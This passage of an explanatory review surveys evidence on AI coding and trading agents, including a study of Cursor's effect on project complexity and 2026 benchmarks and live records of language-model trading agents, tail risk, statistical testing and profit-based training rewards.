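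Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. After accounting for project size, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher than in comparable projects. Cursor seems to have helped people write more code with about the usual number of warnings per line. The whole project still becomes harder to maintain, which checking one patch at a time wouldn't show.

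He and colleagues also estimate that extra complexity slows later work. Their model implies that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added the following month by about 39%. The paper gives the reduction as 64.5%, but that figure is the increase the model predicts from halving complexity.

This effect is probably too small to explain why the early gain vanished. A 41.6% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, while by the same model's estimate, Cursor itself nearly tripled them. He and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Projects did continue to add code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings.

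The study covers only early versions of Cursor, and a settings file shows only that somebody tried it. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not the effect of using AI at all. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because a good developer may solve a problem by deleting code.

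All the studies in this section use public repositories, where volunteers can abandon a tool or a project at any time. Companies may require reviews and tests that catch more faults before merging. They may also keep using an agent long after volunteers would have stopped, which gives any extra complexity more time to build up.

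## Trading agents: benchmarks and live records

A trading account's balance provides a score as soon as an episode ends, but it is an imperfect verifier. A few months of profit may come from a rising market or luck, and the balance doesn't include losses that haven't happened yet.

The worry about training trading agents on end-of-period profit combines three claims: that the agents take tail risk, that short tests fail to reveal it, and that the training causes it. The benchmarks and live records published in 2026 mostly cover general-purpose language models that were not trained on trading profit, so they can provide evidence about the first two claims but not the third.

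### Profit from holding the market

An agent that keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash gains about 6% when the index rises 12%, without making a single good decision. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, separates this kind of profit from skill with a regression on daily returns:

return above the safe rate = α + β × market return + returns from investment styles + noise

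Beta (β) measures how strongly the account moves with the market. The styles are tilts towards small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Alpha (α) is the return that the market and these styles don't explain, and it is the only part that might reflect skill in choosing stocks.

Wang gave six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta $100,000 each to invest in 56 large US companies. The agents placed orders after every fifth trading day and couldn't borrow. In the runs below, Wang hid company names and dates to make it harder for the models to use what they remembered.

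| Period | Index fund's return | Index fund's largest drawdown | Average returns of the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | +12.1% | 8.9% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| 2022, a falling market | −18.6% | 24.5% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| 2020, a crash and rebound | +17.2% | 33.7% | +0.9% to +25.4% |

All six models lost less than the index in 2022, but on average they held only 44% of their money in stocks that year. A test on 2022 alone would have made them look good. Across all 91 runs, including those with real names, no run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return. When Wang replaced each traded stock with a random one from the same industry, performance was about the same.

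In the 2020 crash, these agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. They sold as prices fell, whereas Lo's second imaginary fund copied an option seller by buying more. In a separate study, Wang let three models invest up to twice their capital, and none of them borrowed. These agents timed the market badly, but they didn't seek out the risk of rare, ruinous losses.

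### Luck and the length of a test

Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so one run per model couldn't reliably rank most of them. If results follow a bell curve, a tester would need about 19 runs of each model to measure the difference between two models with a standard error of 1.5 points. But all 38 runs would cover the same market days, so they would be weak evidence of how either model would do in another year.

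Wang's estimate of alpha for a single run had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. Reducing this to 1.5 points, enough to detect a true alpha of 3%, would take about 23 years of similar data.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, gives a similar rule based on the Sharpe ratio, the measure of return relative to risk used earlier:

*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)

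A *t*-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A strategy with a respectable true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years to reach that threshold. Profit alone is much weaker evidence. In one of Gencay's tests, a portfolio with randomly chosen weights gained 23% over nine years, so it would have passed a check that only required a profit.

This rule protects against luck but not against tail risk. Lo's imaginary option-selling fund had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, so it would have reached a *t* of 2 in just over a year. More sophisticated versions of the test lower a strategy's score for occasional large losses, but only if those losses occurred during the test period.

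### Correcting for the number of strategies tried

An agent can test dozens of strategies before its user sees one result. The best of them will look good even if none has any value, much like the best of Lo's 30 unskilled funds. Gencay therefore records every strategy the agent tests and compares the winner with the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would be expected to produce:

luck threshold = *s* × [0.42 × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 × *z*(1 − 1/(*eN*))]

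Here *N* is the number of strategies tried, *s* is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, *e* is about 2.718, and *z*(*p*) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability *p*. The threshold is about 1.6*s* for 10 strategies, 2.5*s* for 102 and 3.9*s* for 10,000.

In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading US stocks. Reference strategies brought the record to 102 trials, which put the threshold at 1.21. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021, above the threshold but not by enough for 95% confidence. From 2022 to 2025, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 and it gained 4.7%, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

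Reinforcement learning on past prices is also a search, since every update favours behaviour that happened to make money on those dates. The number of strategies it tries is hard to count, so a developer has to keep some years out of training. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found that only 50 of 80 published trading systems reported splitting their data consistently by time, and only 47 reported including trading costs.

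Corrections of this kind don't help if the simulator lets a strategy use information that wasn't yet available. Wang tested a rule that bought stocks after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the simulator matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% a trade, because it could trade at the 4 p.m. close on news published that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07% a trade. Gencay built a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed every statistical test with a Sharpe ratio of about 35.

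### Agents that trade options

Options give an agent a direct way to take tail risk. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiveOption*, let eight language models trade options in a replay of the 2025 market. The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Overlay:** the agent holds a stock and either buys options to protect against a fall or sells options for income.
- **Earnings:** the agent bets on how a stock will move around a company's earnings announcement.
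- **Same-day trading:** the agent trades options that expire at the end of the day.

In the overlay task, buying protection reduced the maximum drawdown for seven of the eight models, by 1.5 to 9.2 percentage points. But all eight earned less than they would have by just holding the stocks. Selling options for income also lowered returns for seven models.

Every model had a median loss in both of the other tasks. Average returns ranged from −1.81% to +0.40% per earnings announcement, and from −0.73% to +0.14% per day of same-day trading. Three models had a positive average in same-day trading, but the simulation assumed almost no trading costs, and more realistic costs removed all three profits.

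Across these 1,571 episodes, Luo and colleagues counted 38 unusually large gains and only 5 unusually large losses. The agents' positions also lost value as time passed, as option buyers' positions typically do. The agents usually lost a little and occasionally gained a lot, the reverse of an option seller's record.

Training the models on profit could push them from buying options towards selling them. In same-day trading, they lost money in 53% to 75% of sessions, and a profit-or-loss check would have given them no reward for those sessions.

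Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the information that three of the models received. The results for same-day trading were:

| Information removed | Trades per session | Average maximum drawdown | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 4.4% | – |
| The agent's own portfolio | 16.1 | 12.4% | +2.36 points |
| Risk measures and prices over several timescales | 4.4 | 1.0% | +0.25 points |
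| Task rules | 30.7 | 4.5% | +0.31 points |

The Greeks are risk measures that show how an option's value responds to changes in price, time and volatility. Without them, the agents almost stopped trading, which explains the smaller drawdown. When agents couldn't see their own portfolio, drawdown nearly tripled while the average return rose, so a developer who compared only average returns would have preferred the version with deeper losses. The rise was not statistically significant, though, and the median return fell for all three models.

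### Two fleets of trading agents

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two systems that their own company, DX Research Group, ran between February and August 2026. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded 12 highly speculative cryptocurrencies for 21 days. The median account lost about half its value, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees.

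The second system had between 500 and 599 agents over its lifetime, with about 100 active at a time. They traded *perpetuals*, contracts that follow the price of an asset and let the agent bet more than it puts down. Most accounts used pretend money at live prices. The agents won 41% of their trades over four days in August, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange.

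Barton and colleagues compared 8 trading styles, 6 prompts and 9 groups of users in the second fleet, and found none whose average profit was clearly above zero. Positions opened on the same day tend to win or lose together, so the researchers treated each day as one observation. Treating each position as independent made the uncertainty intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, because the 6,400 positions contained only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The team had earlier announced two profitable groups, but withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded.

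This fleet did take tail risk. The exchange *liquidates* a position, or closes it by force, when losses have nearly used up the money behind it. Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions.

The agents typically took positions worth five times their stake, whether the asset was calm or volatile. At that level, a 20% move against the position loses the whole stake. A move that size would be about 13 times a typical day's movement for the calmest sixth of positions, but only about 2.3 times for the most volatile sixth.

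The risk of liquidation came largely from how users set up their agents. Users chose a risk level and a trading frequency, and 62% of liquidations came from agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting, which held about 11% of positions. About 1.4% of the remaining positions were liquidated. If those liquidations were independent, a test of 20 positions would contain none 76% of the time. This is good evidence that a short test can miss the losses that matter most. The simulated accounts probably understate the problem, because they liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have and left out some trading costs.

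### Limits outside the model

One remedy is an order that closes a position automatically. Barton and colleagues examined a pair of orders placed when a position opens, one to close it after a 2% loss and the other after a 4% gain. The pair improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position (interval 0.21 to 0.57), and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

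An agent can plan every exit correctly and still be exposed if its protective orders aren't in place. During one 48-hour period, a limit on the number of automatic orders caused an error, the system didn't retry after the error, and 24 of 35 newly opened positions had no protective order. Barton and colleagues recommend a single operation that opens a position only if its protection can be set up at the same time.

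Written instructions had mixed results. In Wang's tests, telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets reduced its maximum drawdown by 9.4 percentage points on average. Barton and colleagues had agents calculate how far a price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as before and had more liquidations (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Unlike the cash rule, this instruction did not specify what agents should hold.

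Luo and colleagues argue that prompts can't reliably prevent dangerous option trades, because one position can lose more than the entire account. They want separate software to check every order against limits on the maximum loss per trade, the borrowing required and the portfolio's Value at Risk. They base this argument on how options work, as their experiments didn't compare agents with and without such limits. The limit on maximum loss seems the most useful against option selling, because Value at Risk can miss the rare losses from selling options.

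In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena examined seven academic trading systems with public code and found that none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. They also studied 26 options-trading agents from brokers and open-source developers in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), and recommended enforcing loss limits at the point where an order leaves the system.

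### Does training on profit cause tail risk?

Developers train language models on rewards of this kind. *Alpha-R1* (2025) describes a model that learns to select trading signals through the same kind of group-based update as Mehta and colleagues' coding agents. The reward is based on how far the model's return exceeds a benchmark over a fixed holding period, so a loss on the day after that period can't affect it. *Trade-R1* (2026) adds a check on the model's reasoning, which may discourage lucky guesses, but the return still excludes later losses.

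*GIFT* (2026) warns that a trading policy can raise its short-term return while also increasing its drawdown, so its method adds risk signals such as the current drawdown to the reward. This warning shows that specialists take the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure the problem. A brief search found no experiment that trained a language model on end-of-period profit and tested whether it then took more tail risk.

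The closest experiment is in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024). It uses a small neural network to protect a trader who has sold an option on a stock. The stock starts at 100, and the trader receives 3.16 for the option. Every day for 63 trading days, the network chooses how many shares to hold so that gains on the shares offset what the trader may owe. The standard method, *delta hedging*, sets the number of shares by how much the option's value changes when the stock price moves.

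The researchers trained several versions on 400,000 simulated price histories each and changed only the objective. The objective was always to raise the average of the worst results, but the share of results counted as worst varied. An average over the worst 99% is almost the same as average profit, while an average over the worst 5% mainly reflects large losses.

| Results included in the objective | Average profit compared with delta hedging | Correlation with delta hedging's share holdings |
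|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | +1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | +1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

The versions trained on nearly all results mostly speculated instead of hedging. They made much more on average than delta hedging but were far more likely to suffer an extreme loss. The versions trained on the worst 5% or 15% of results behaved much like delta hedging but reduced large losses slightly.

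This is good evidence that the choice of reward can cause a learning agent to take tail risk, because François and colleagues kept the market and the network the same. But the extreme losses occurred before the end of the episode and counted fully in the reward. The network learned to take this risk because the average profit was high enough to make up for the losses. The experiment therefore doesn't test a reward that stops before the loss occurs, or one that counts every loss equally regardless of size. The causal claim for language models trained on such rewards still rests on theory.

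The effect also depends on the setup. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) tested a related system under several risk objectives and found no sign that it added speculation to its hedges. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen (2026) trained an agent on real market history, including crashes, and tested it on data from 2018 to 2023. Its average loss in the worst cases was 3.1% smaller than with delta hedging, and it did better than versions trained in simulated markets. The improvement is small and comes from one period, so a different crash could reverse it.
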